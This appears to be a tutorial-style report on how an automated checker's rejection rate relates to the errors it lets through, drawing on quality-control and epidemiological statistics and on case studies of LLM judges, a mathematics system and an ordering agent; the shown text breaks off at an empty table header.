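# What an automated checker's rejection rate reveals about the errors it lets through

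## The checker, its two kinds of mistake, and the numbers an operator sees

An automated checker is a program that accepts or rejects each output of another system, which in AI is called the *generator*. The *checker* may be a set of unit tests, a rule that compares an answer with an answer key, or a second language model, called a *judge*. Whoever runs such a system (the operator) can count how many outputs the checker rejected. But checkers make mistakes, so the operator would also like to know how many of the accepted outputs are wrong.

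In late 2025, a review model at OpenAI read every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code), as Trębacz (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used judges to filter machine-written mathematics before human experts reviewed it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes legal software in which judges grade contract edits. Developers also use checkers' verdicts as the reward when they train language models, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed the errors in this practice across 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*.

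### One thousand answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to customers' questions. A judge reads each answer and rejects some, and the company sends out the rest. Of the 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge rejects 80 of those and lets 20 through. It also rejects 18 of the 900 correct answers.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 (errors caught) | 18 (false rejections) | 98 |
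| Accepted | 20 (errors missed) | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe this table:

- The **incoming error rate**, *p*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before checking: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The **sensitivity**, *s*, is the probability that the checker rejects an output that is wrong: 80 of 100, or 80%. What remains, 1 − *s*, is the **miss rate**, here 20%.
- The **false rejection rate**, *f*, is the probability that the checker rejects an output that is correct: 18 of 900, or 2%.
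- The **rejection rate**, *r*, is the share of all outputs that the checker rejects: 98 of 1,000, or 9.8%.
- The **escaped error rate**, *e*, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong: 20 of 902, or about 2.2%.

The first three fix the other two. Rejections come from wrong outputs that the checker catches and from correct outputs that it rejects by mistake, so

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.08 + 0.018 = 0.098.

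Escaped errors are the wrong outputs that the checker misses, as a share of everything it accepts:

*e* = *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*) = 0.02/0.902 ≈ 0.022.

Error rates depend on the denominator. The 20 wrong answers that the judge misses are 20% of all wrong answers but 2.2% of the answers shipped, and a vendor could report either figure. Similarly, the false rejections are 2% of the correct answers but 18% of the rejected ones, so a reviewer who reads only rejected answers will greatly overestimate *f*.

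Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a judge's performance. This judge gives the right verdict on 962 answers out of 1,000, an accuracy of 96.2%, but a judge that accepted everything would score 90% on the same answers without catching any errors. Nie and colleagues point out that when correct outputs are rare, rejecting every candidate can also yield high accuracy.

A checker's overall error rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake it tends to make. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The adjusted odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct. (For the judge in the table, the corresponding ratio is about 12.) Nearly all the danger in such a checker comes from the errors it misses.

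### What the operator sees

This pipeline's log holds two numbers, 98 rejected and 902 accepted. It doesn't include the table's four inner cells or column totals, because filling them in requires knowing which answers are wrong. If the operator had an easy way to know that, they would use it as the checker. People can't read everything either. The post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that coding systems quickly write more than humans can thoroughly review.

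So the operator has to infer the escaped error rate, and many different rates fit the two totals. Each case in the table below would produce the same log.

| Wrong answers in the 1,000 | Errors caught | False rejections | Rejected | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 98 (*s* = 100%) | 0 (*f* = 0%) | 98 | 902 | 0 (*e* = 0%) |
| 100 | 80 (*s* = 80%) | 18 (*f* = 2%) | 98 | 902 | 20 (*e* = 2.2%) |
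| 300 | 84 (*s* = 28%) | 14 (*f* = 2%) | 98 | 902 | 216 (*e* = 23.9%) |

In the top row, every answer that reaches a customer is correct. In the bottom row, almost one in four is wrong, which could happen if the judge has the same gaps in its knowledge as the generator. An operator can't calculate *e* from the log alone, because the log supplies only the equation for *r*, which has three unknowns (*p*, *s* and *f*). An operator who learns *s* and *f* from another source can solve that equation for *p* and then calculate *e*.

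In the middle row, the rejection rate (9.8%) is close to the true incoming error rate (10%) only because the 18 correct answers that the judge rejected nearly offset the 20 errors that it missed. Yang and Chang (2014), in *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector*, worked out when the two kinds of mistake cancel exactly, which in the present notation is at *p* = *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*). For this judge, that is an incoming error rate of 9.1%. The rejection rate overstates *p* below that point and understates it above.

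The problem came from a Korean maker of backlights for flat screens, whose quality managers suspected that the buyer's inspector always found too many defects. The managers ran trials with an inspector who wrongly rejected an estimated 0.86% of good units and missed 4.50% of bad ones. At those rates, wrong rejections would equal misses if about 16% of units were bad, but the factory's actual defect rate was in the hundreds or thousands per million. At 1,000 bad units per million, such an inspector would reject about 9,500 units, roughly 8,600 of them good. The managers were right, and inspection errors at these rates are enough to explain the excess without any bias or bad faith by the buyer.

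### The same quantities under other names

The research literature uses other names for all of these rates, and sometimes names that mean the opposite. The confusion starts with the word "positive", which fields define differently. In medicine, a positive test is one that finds the disease, so by that convention the defect is the positive class. Papers on AI verifiers usually count a *correct* answer as positive, so a "true negative" in such a paper is a wrong answer that the verifier rejects.

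| Quantity | AI verifier papers | Medical screening | Factory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 − solver accuracy | prevalence | fraction defective |
| *s* | true negative rate | sensitivity | 1 − type II error |
| 1 − *s* | false positive rate | false negative rate | type II error |
| *f* | false negative rate | 1 − specificity | type I error |
| *r* | share rejected | share of positive tests | apparent fraction defective |
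| *e* | 1 − precision | 1 − negative predictive value | average outgoing quality |

The medical column follows the definitions in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. In medicine, a "false positive" is a healthy person whom the test flags, which corresponds to *f*, but Gupta and Joshi use the term for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which is a miss. They cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. That verifier has a sensitivity of 66.4% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%. A reader who applied the medical definitions would swap the two mistakes and conclude that it catches about 84% of errors. A rule-based checker on the same problems had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so it caught every error but rejected about a tenth of the correct answers.

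Nie and colleagues aimed to maximise the true negative rate (*s*) while keeping the false negative rate (*f*) below a limit. On one set of competition problems, with *f* capped at 5%, their method raised *s* from 38% (for a judge that votes repeatedly) to 70%, using the same underlying model. They use *p* for the share of solutions that are valid, which is 1 − *p* in this report.

Composite scores can also be expressed in terms of *s* and *f*. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written checking programs, adds the true positive and true negative percentages and subtracts 100. Apart from the averaging over tasks, this score is *s* − *f* in percentage points, so the judge in the example would score 78. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores zero, which avoids the defect of plain accuracy.

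*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share that were correct before checking. This is *p* − *e*, or 7.8 points for the judge in the example. Verifier gain is arguably closer to what an operator cares about, since it depends on the generator as well as the checker.

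Code review reverses the terms again, because its positive class is the bug. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recall is the share of real issues that the reviewer finds, which corresponds to *s*, and precision is the share of reported issues that are real. For the table of 1,000 answers, that definition gives a precision of 80 of 98, or 82%, while the definition used by Lu and colleagues gives 882 of 902, or 98%. Both figures are correct because they describe different rows of the table.

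### Where the theory comes from

Nearly all of this arithmetic is older than language models. Factories that could not afford to test every item used acceptance sampling, in which they took a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample. *Single Sampling and Double Inspection Tables* (1941) presented four sets of acceptance sampling tables that had already helped the Bell telephone system cut costs and control quality.

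The classical plans assumed an inspector who never made mistakes. *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error*, a 1967 Texas Tech thesis, pointed out that a real inspector may classify a good item as bad or a bad item as good. Engineers already knew this (Juran had published an article on inspectors' errors in 1935), but assuming perfect inspection simplified the calculations. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974) acknowledged that the assumption was convenient but said it "ignores considerable evidence that most inspection operations are error prone".

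The assumption also makes the operator's question unnecessary. If an inspector who never errs looks at every item, the rejection rate equals the share of incoming items that are bad, and no bad item gets through.

In the 1970s, researchers added both kinds of mistake to the formulas. *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures* (Duffuaa and Khan, 2005) reports that Ayoub, Lambert and Walvekar (1970) gave formulas for outgoing quality and the total amount of inspection under inspector error, and that Collins, Case and Bennett (1973) added the effect on the probability of accepting a lot. Case, Bennett and Schmidt (1975) then wrote a paper on outgoing quality alone.

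The equation for *r* above is central to this work. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) gives it for the "apparent" fraction defective and includes an example with lots of 4,000 items, samples of 150 and a limit of five defects. An inspector who missed 15% of defects raised the outgoing defect rate whatever the incoming rate was. False rejections lowered it because more lots failed and went through full screening. An AI checker usually reads every output, so the rules about lots and samples don't apply, but the equation for a single item applies unchanged.

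The convenient assumption that an inspector's two error rates stay constant was still in use after the 1970s. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* argued that both rates change systematically with the quality of the incoming items, the complexity of each item, and other factors. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) later modeled an inspector whose error rates change with the share of incoming items that are defective. The same concern applies to *s* and *f* for a judge, and there is no obvious reason to think it is smaller there.

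Epidemiologists arrived at the same equation for screening tests, which also make both kinds of mistake. Researchers use these tests to estimate a disease's prevalence, or how common it is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence and gave the correction.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a rapid HIV test that 225 pregnant women and girls took in a survey in East Africa. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test's sensitivity was 94.1% and its false positive rate (in the medical sense) was 3.1%. With those figures the estimated prevalence falls to 2.4%, which would mean about seven of the twelve positives were false. The standard error is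 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Edwards and colleagues note that epidemiologists still overwhelmingly ignore measurement error, and they suspect the largest obstacle to using the correction is a lack of good information about how often the test errs.

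## From the rejection rate to the escaped error rate

When *s* and *f* are known, calculating the escaped error rate, *e*, from the rejection rate takes two steps. The first step is to find the incoming error rate, *p*, and the second is to use *p* to find *e*.

### Working backwards

The starting point is the equation for the rejection rate, *r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

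*r* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*).

This is a straight line. If none of the outputs are wrong, the checker rejects only by mistake, and *r* equals *f*. If all of them are wrong, *r* equals *s*. In between, *r* moves from *f* to *s* in proportion to *p*, so *p* is the fraction of that distance that *r* has covered:

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

The judge that read 1,000 customer answers had *f* = 2%, *s* = 80% and *r* = 9.8%. Its rejection rate is 7.8 points above *f*, and *s* is 78 points above *f*, so *p* is 7.8/78, or 10%. This matches the 100 wrong answers in the example.

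This formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Epidemiologists usually write it in an equivalent form that uses the specificity, 1 − *f*. Laliberté, Joseph and Gold (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, derive it for diagnoses of schizophrenia in Quebec's health insurance records. Earlier studies had treated the recorded diagnoses as error-free, which amounts to setting *s* to 1 and *f* to 0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula to correct the accuracy scores that judges give to language models.

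The second step uses the equation for the escaped error rate, *e* = *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*). Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the same identity for language models that judge their own answers. Substituting the expression for *p* gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*)(1 − *s*)/((*s* − *f*)(1 − *r*)).

The table below applies this formula to a checker that rejects 10% of outputs. Each cell is the escaped error rate.

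| | *s* = 90% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| *f* = 5% | 0.7% | 6.2% | 29.6% |
| *f* = 9% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 8.1% |

The top row is easy to check by counting. Out of 1,000 outputs, the checker rejects 100, and with *f* = 0 all of those are real errors. At 90% sensitivity, it misses one error for every nine it catches, so about 11 get through. At 50%, it misses one for each one it catches, so 100 get through. At 20%, it misses four for each one it catches, so 400 of the 900 accepted outputs are wrong.

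*e* falls as you go down a column because more of the 100 rejections are correct outputs and fewer are errors. The table holds the rejection rate fixed, so a higher *f* has to go with a better generator. With the same generator, rejecting more correct outputs raises *e*. Suppose the judge of the 1,000 customer answers had *f* = 20% instead of 2%. It would reject 180 correct answers instead of 18, and the same 20 errors would make up 2.7% of the 740 accepted answers, up from 2.2%.

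### What partial knowledge is worth

Operators often know only one of the two error rates, or neither. The next table shows what they can infer in each case when the checker rejects 10% of outputs.

| What the operator knows | Incoming error rate *p* | Escaped error rate *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Only *r* | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| *r*, and *f* = 0% | 10% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| *r*, and *s* = 50% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 11.1% |
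| *r*, *s* = 50% and *f* = 5% | 11.1% | 6.2% |

If only *r* is known, the accepted outputs could be all correct or all wrong. A 10% rejection rate could come from a perfect checker, which lets no errors through, or from a checker that catches a tenth of the errors from a generator that is always wrong, in which case every accepted output is wrong. Assuming that the checker does better than chance doesn't narrow this range, because the second checker could have *f* = 0, which would satisfy the assumption.

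If *f* is zero, every rejected output is wrong, so *p* is at least *r*. But this is only a lower limit on *p*, and an operator worried about escaped errors needs an upper one.

Knowing *s* does give an upper limit, provided *s* is greater than *r*. The worst case is *f* = 0, where all the rejections are errors caught and so imply the largest number of errors missed. Any false rejections reduce that number. The top row of the earlier table is therefore a ceiling for an operator who has no idea what *f* is:

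*e* ≤ *r*(1 − *s*)/(*s*(1 − *r*)).

The ceiling falls as *s* rises, so a minimum value for *s* is enough to calculate one. If the checker catches at least half of all errors and rejects 10% of outputs, no more than about 11% of the accepted outputs are wrong. An operator with money to measure only one of the two rates should arguably measure sensitivity.

A longer log measures *r* more precisely but still gives only one equation for three unknowns. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, describe the same problem for an inspector who counts the defects on each item. Ten defects per item and a 40% chance of spotting each one produce the same distribution of counts as five defects per item and an 80% chance. Examining more items can't distinguish the two cases; that requires a second inspector or outside information about the first.

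The rejection rate is even less informative when the operator chooses it. Gulati and Wunder study a system that scores each answer and sends a fixed share of answers, those with the lowest scores, to review. If that share is 5%, *r* is 5% regardless of what the generator produced. They compared two ways of scoring the same answers, one using the probability that the judge assigned to a "yes" verdict and the other using a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations. With 5% of answers under review, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the judge's own score did, across three models and two sets of mathematics problems.

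So two checkers with the same rejection rate on the same answers let through different numbers of errors. By the identity, at a given rejection rate, *e* falls by *p*/(1 − *r*) for each additional unit of sensitivity. For example, if 20% of the answers were wrong, ten more percentage points of sensitivity would lower the escaped error rate by about two points.

### When the checker hardly discriminates

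Both formulas divide by *s* − *f*, the gap between how often the checker rejects wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. When the gap is small, a small change in *r* produces a large change in *p*.

Suppose the rejection rate rises from 10% to 11%. If the checker rejects 90% of errors (*s*) and 5% of correct items (*f*), the implied incoming error rate (*p*) rises from 5.9% to 7.1%, and the escaped error rate (*e*) stays below 1%. With *s* = 20% and *f* = 5%, the same change raises *p* from 33% to 40% and *e* from 30% to 36%. With *s* = 12% and *f* = 8%, *p* rises from 50% to 75%.

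A change of one point can easily be noise, because in a log of 1,000 outputs the standard error of a 10% rejection rate is about 0.95 points. Dividing by the gap, *s* − *f*, gives the standard error of *p*, which is about 1 point for the first checker, 6 for the second and 24 for the third. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance has (*s* − *f*)² in the denominator, so a checker with half the gap needs about four times as many outputs for the same precision. Uncertainty about *s* and *f* adds to this error.

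When *s* equals *f*, the rejection rate equals *f* for every value of *p*, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. A judge that rejected every tenth answer without reading it would behave this way, and the answers it accepted would be as error-prone as the ones it received. Even a judge with high sensitivity can come close to this. If it rejects 90% of wrong answers and 88% of correct ones, it catches most errors, but its rejection rate is nearly useless for estimating how many there were. Lee and colleagues assume that *s* is greater than *f*, which rules out judges that do no better than guessing.

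The straight line also provides a check on the inputs, because the rejection rate has to lie between *f* and *s*, apart from random variation. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of the correct answers in a calibration set (outputs with trusted labels) but rejects only 3% of all answers in use, the formula returns a negative incoming error rate. With a large log, the likely explanation is that the judge's false rejection rate is lower on live answers than it was on the calibration set, and its sensitivity may have changed too. Lee and colleagues reasonably cut off values below 0 or above 1 when they report an interval, but an operator who sees only the corrected figure of zero would miss this sign that the calibration results may not apply to live answers.

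### A checker that rejects nothing

Some checkers reject nothing over a long run. The formula then gives *p* = −*f*/(*s* − *f*), which is zero or less. This estimate is unreliable because the checker may have missed every error. A more useful figure is the highest *p* at which a run with no rejections would still be plausible.

Suppose a judge catches 20% of errors and rejects none of 100 outputs. It misses each error with probability 0.8, so it would miss 14 errors in a row with probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. The batch could contain ten errors, but it probably doesn't contain 14 or more.

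The general version treats each output as a separate trial. The checker rejects any given output with probability at least *ps*, so the probability of no rejections among *n* outputs is at most (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when *ps* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 95% confidence, then,

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*).

Statisticians call the 3/*n* part the rule of three. For *n* = 100 and *s* = 0.2, the limit is 15% on the incoming error rate and about 12% on the escaped error rate. A thousand outputs without a rejection would lower the limit on the incoming error rate to 1.5%.

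The limit depends on *s* as much as on *n*. If a judge catches 90% of errors and rejects none of 100 outputs, the limit on *p* is about 3%. With the same 100 outputs, the limit is 60% at *s* = 5% and 100% at *s* = 3%, where the result no longer constrains *p*. If the operator can't rule out that *s* is zero, the limit stays at 100% however many outputs the judge checks.

The calculation also assumes that the outputs are independent and that *s* applies to the errors this generator makes. If a generator repeats one mistake a hundred times and the checker never detects it, the hundred outputs are closer to a single trial than to a hundred independent ones.

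Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) take a stronger position in *Catching One in Five*. They studied a restaurant-ordering agent whose automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations, and they conclude that anyone given such a rate "cannot bound the true rate at all without independent (human) data". They argue that the Rogan-Gladen formula returns zero or less for this gate, although human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

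This shows that the formula's point estimate fails, but the formula could still give an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that zero flags in 100 conversations is compatible with a true flag rate of up to 3.7%, using a slightly more cautious method than the rule of three. They also give a rough pooled estimate that the gate catches 18% of problems. If that figure applied to conversations, dividing 3.7% by 18% would give an upper limit of about 21% on the share of conversations that are defective.

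It probably doesn't apply, though. The 18% counts recurring patterns of failure, not individual conversations, and the gate's verdict didn't depend on the judge's quality scores. The gate's sensitivity to most quality defects may well have been zero, in which case the lack of flags puts no limit on how common those defects were. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about their own gate and about any zero rate that comes without information on the checker, but their claim is too strong as a general statement about gates that flag nothing. A measurement of *s* made elsewhere is enough to give a limit if it also holds for the outputs in question.

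The same inequality works in the other direction. When reviewers already know of 23 defects and the gate caught none of them, the rule of three limits *s* to at most 3/23, or 13%, the figure Zhang and colleagues report.

### What happens to the rejected outputs

The formula for *e* assumes that the operator discards rejected outputs. Factories often used *rectifying inspection* instead, which Minitab's *What is an average outgoing quality (AOQ) curve?* describes as removing, reworking or replacing the defective items.

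Suppose staff replace the 98 answers the judge rejected with answers they know are correct. The company now sends out 1,000 answers instead of 902, and the same 20 are wrong. The outgoing error rate is *p*(1 − *s*), or 2.0%, compared with 2.2% when the company discards the rejects. Replacement always gives the lower figure because it spreads the same missed errors over more outputs. The difference is slight at a rejection rate of 10%, but at 70%, *e* is more than three times *p*(1 − *s*).

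The effect of false rejections also depends on the policy. When the operator discards rejects, each false rejection removes a correct output from the accepted group and slightly raises that group's error rate. When the operator replaces them, a false rejection swaps one correct output for another, which takes effort but leaves the outgoing error rate unchanged.

Quality engineers call the share of defective items among those leaving inspection *average outgoing quality*, or AOQ, a confusing name because a higher value is worse. Khan and Duffuaa define it as the number of defective components leaving inspection divided by the number accepted. The formula depends on the policy for rejected items, and Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived one for each of nine policies.

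Most of the classical formulas describe sampling, where a factory fully inspects only the lots whose samples fail. In Minitab's example, an inspector samples 52 pens from a lot of 5,000. If 1.5% of the pens are defective, the average outgoing quality is 1.42% defective. Inspection barely lowers the defect rate because most lots pass the sample inspection and go out with nearly all their defects.

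The same kind of plan does much better with worse shipments. Khan and Duffuaa's example plan uses samples of 150 from lots of 4,000. If the factory replaces every item it rejects with a good one and inspectors never err, the outgoing defect rate peaks at about 2%, when roughly 3% of incoming items are defective. The outgoing rate falls as shipments get worse than that, because more lots fail the sample and a failed lot gets a full inspection that removes every defect. At an incoming rate of 8%, only 0.13% of outgoing items are defective. The peak is called the average outgoing quality limit, and it made these plans attractive because it was supposed to cap the defect rate whatever the supplier sent.

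That guarantee fails when inspectors make errors. If they miss 15% of defects, the outgoing rate at 8% incoming is about 1.6%, about twelve times higher. Full inspection of a failed lot leaves 15% of its defects in place, so for very bad lots the outgoing rate approaches 0.15*p* and keeps rising with *p*.

An AI checker that reads every output is in this position from the start, with no cap on the outgoing error rate. If the generator gets worse while the checker's error rates stay the same, more errors get through under either policy. A third policy, common in AI, sends a rejected output back to the generator for another attempt. Neither formula covers this policy without changes, because the replacement may be wrong too.

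### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

A checker can have a high rejection rate and still let many errors through, as a Google DeepMind study shows. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a mathematics system called Aletheia on 700 problems in December 2025. All 700 were listed as open in an online database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

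*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia as a generator, a verifier and a reviser that work in a loop until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. On the 700 Erdős problems, the loop ended with a potentially correct response for 212 and no approved solution for the other 488, which is a rejection rate of 70% when counted by problem.

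Mathematicians then graded the 212 responses. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed, so the escaped error rate was 68.5%.

The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 relied on an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. If these count as wrong too, the escaped error rate rises to 93.5%. A formal proof checker would catch flawed proofs but could still approve a valid proof of the wrong statement.

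The human grading also had errors. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant area, and Feng and colleagues write that prioritizing speed at this stage may have made the judgments noisier. Some of the 137 may be correct solutions that a hurried grader marked wrong, but only a great many such mistakes would change the conclusion.

The verifier may have caught most of the errors. Nobody reports how many of the 488 unapproved attempts were correct. If none were, then excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia produced 625 wrong solutions and stopped 488 of them, a sensitivity of 78% for the loop as a whole. If some of the 488 were correct, the true figure is lower. The judge of customer answers had nearly the same sensitivity, 80%, but only 2.2% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Its accepted answers contained a smaller share of errors because the incoming error rate was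 10%, compared with about 91% here. If 91% of the answers that judge received were wrong, about two thirds of those it accepted would be wrong.

The verifier was still useful. On the same assumption, it raised the share of technically correct solutions from about 9% to 31.5%, and it cut the number of responses the mathematicians had to read from 700 to 212. The rejected responses could not be replaced with correct ones, as a factory would replace defective items, because there is no stock of correct solutions to open problems.

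The paper that introduced Aletheia also gives results for easier problems, which allow a comparison across difficulty.

| Problems | Share with no solution returned | Wrong among the solutions returned |
|---|---|---|
| 30 at olympiad level | 3% | about 2% |
| PhD-level exercises | over 40% | under 18% |
| 700 Erdős problems | 70% | 68.5% |

The escaped error rate rose along with the rejection rate. Harder problems lead to more wrong solutions, so an imperfect checker both rejects more and misses more. The comparison is confounded because the Erdős run used a substantially weaker underlying model than the January 2026 version, but the formulas predict that both rates rise when *p* rises and the checker stays about as good.

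The study is also a poor guide to how often AI solves open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the existing literature and some of the 700 were open in name only. The figures describe a system from 2025. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia later had six solutions accepted by a majority of assessors in First Proof, a set of research-level problems. A stronger generator lowers *p*, which would reduce both rejections and escaped errors if the verifier stayed the same.

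## Why a checker catches some errors and misses others

The calculations so far have treated sensitivity as one fixed number. But a checker usually catches some kinds of error far more often than others, so *s* is an average over whatever errors the generator makes. If a share *w*₁ of the errors is of one kind, and the checker catches that kind with probability *s*₁, then

*s* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

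with one term for each kind of error. The probabilities depend on the checker and the shares depend on the generator, so *s* can change while the checker stays exactly the same.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models as checkers of legal citations. The models caught nearly all of the easy errors. In the hard errors, the citation gave the right case but the wrong passage, and the models caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of these in court opinions. They often accepted a wrong passage because it was on the same topic as the claim.

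Suppose a checker catches 98% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones. The share of all errors it catches, *s*, is 88% if four errors in five are easy and 60% if four in five are hard. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the checker makes no false rejections, moving from the first mix to the second lowers the rejection rate from 8.8% to 6.0% and raises the escaped error rate from 1.3% to 4.3%. The lower rejection rate looks like an improvement, even though more of the accepted outputs are wrong.

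A checker's sensitivity to errors from one source may not hold for errors from another. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false bibliography entries, found that three language models caught 92% to 100% of the adversarial entries but only 66% to 73% of the entries that another language model had generated. Testing a checker on the adversarial entries alone would overestimate how well it catches ordinary machine-written ones.

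Some kinds of error are hard for most checkers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models looked for flaws in chains of reasoning about images, and all six, like human readers, had the most trouble with omissions. Noticing a missing premise requires working out what should have been there, which isn't necessary for a contradiction or an invented fact. Prompts that told the models to look for omissions helped, but also led them to reject sound reasoning more often. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges of research agents, several leading models spotted badly structured tool calls more easily than claims that the evidence didn't support.

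### Noticing an error, recording it and acting on it

To reject a wrong output, a system built around a judge has to notice the problem, record it in a usable form and act on the record. Its sensitivity is the product of three probabilities:

*s* = P(notices) × P(records it, having noticed) × P(acts, having recorded it).

If the judge detects 90% of errors, the system correctly records 80% of those, and it acts on half of those records, *s* is 36%. If any of the three probabilities is zero, *s* is zero.

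Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin, and it had trouble at more than one of these points. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program generated test conversations, called rounds, most with five to nine customer messages. A judge marked each round pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug.

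People then read the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls. In one batch they identified nine recurring patterns of failure, of which the automated system had caught two (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). They identified seven further patterns in the batch of 100 rounds where the gate missed all 23 known defects.

The gate flagged nothing because nobody had connected it to the judge's marks. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, and the agent had hung in all of them. The judge had written a note about quality in 144 rounds where the agent responded, and the gate passed them all.

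Labelling was also a problem. The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 rounds. The table shows what the notes described and how the system filed them.

| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under "brand voice" | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Anything else | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 121 | 0 |

The judge put 113 of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart under "brand voice" because it had no category for such problems. Reviewers found 30 patterns across all batches, and half of them didn't fit any of the three categories, such as losing track of the cart or ignoring an allergy. A manager who read only the category totals would have thought the agent had a problem with its tone.

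Better labels alone wouldn't have changed the gate's verdicts, because the gate didn't read them. Connecting the gate to the existing marks would have made it reject some rounds, but for a misleading reason.

It is less clear how well the judge detected defects. Many show up only when a reader compares messages far apart. In one test, a customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm the order. A judge needs context from three messages earlier to check whether the agent confirmed the right order. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge that scores one reply at a time can't do this. But they also conclude from the 125 notes that the judge often detected the defects, and that labelling and wiring caused most of the misses.

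The notes don't establish that, because Zhang and colleagues sorted them by keyword and didn't report how many were correct. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 rounds and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, for a combined total of 16 rounds. If the same 20% of the 220 rounds were defective, that would be about 44 rounds, and at least 81 of the judge's 125 notes would be on rounds where these readers would have found nothing wrong. A gate that failed every round with a note would then have a false rejection rate of at least 46%. Each reader missed defects that the other caught, so both may have missed some, and the true rate could be lower. Still, a judge that comments on more than half of all conversations will mention many real defects even if it is bad at telling them apart from normal behavior.

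The study has other limits. Zhang and colleagues work at the company that makes the agent, and all the data come from one client. The batches were small, and the count of 23 defects rests largely on a single analyst. The test program also deliberately produced many conversations with the kinds of defect that the gate handles worst. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch a larger share of errors in ordinary traffic, where the mix should be easier.

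### When the judge's information is incomplete

The errors a judge notices also depend on the information it is given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well three judges found errors with and without the source text. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, rose from about 0.2 without the source to between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. Adding incomplete information can make a judge worse, though, if the judge relies on it.

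Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which newer documents often replace. Each question asked which document specified a technology on a given date, and the wrong answers cited a document that another had already replaced. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, which were enough to work out the error, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

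In some runs the judge also got a line from an amendment record, which lists the documents that are no longer in force. With a correct record, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it described 24 replaced documents as still in force. The next table shows how many of the 24 errors involving those documents each judge caught.

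| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
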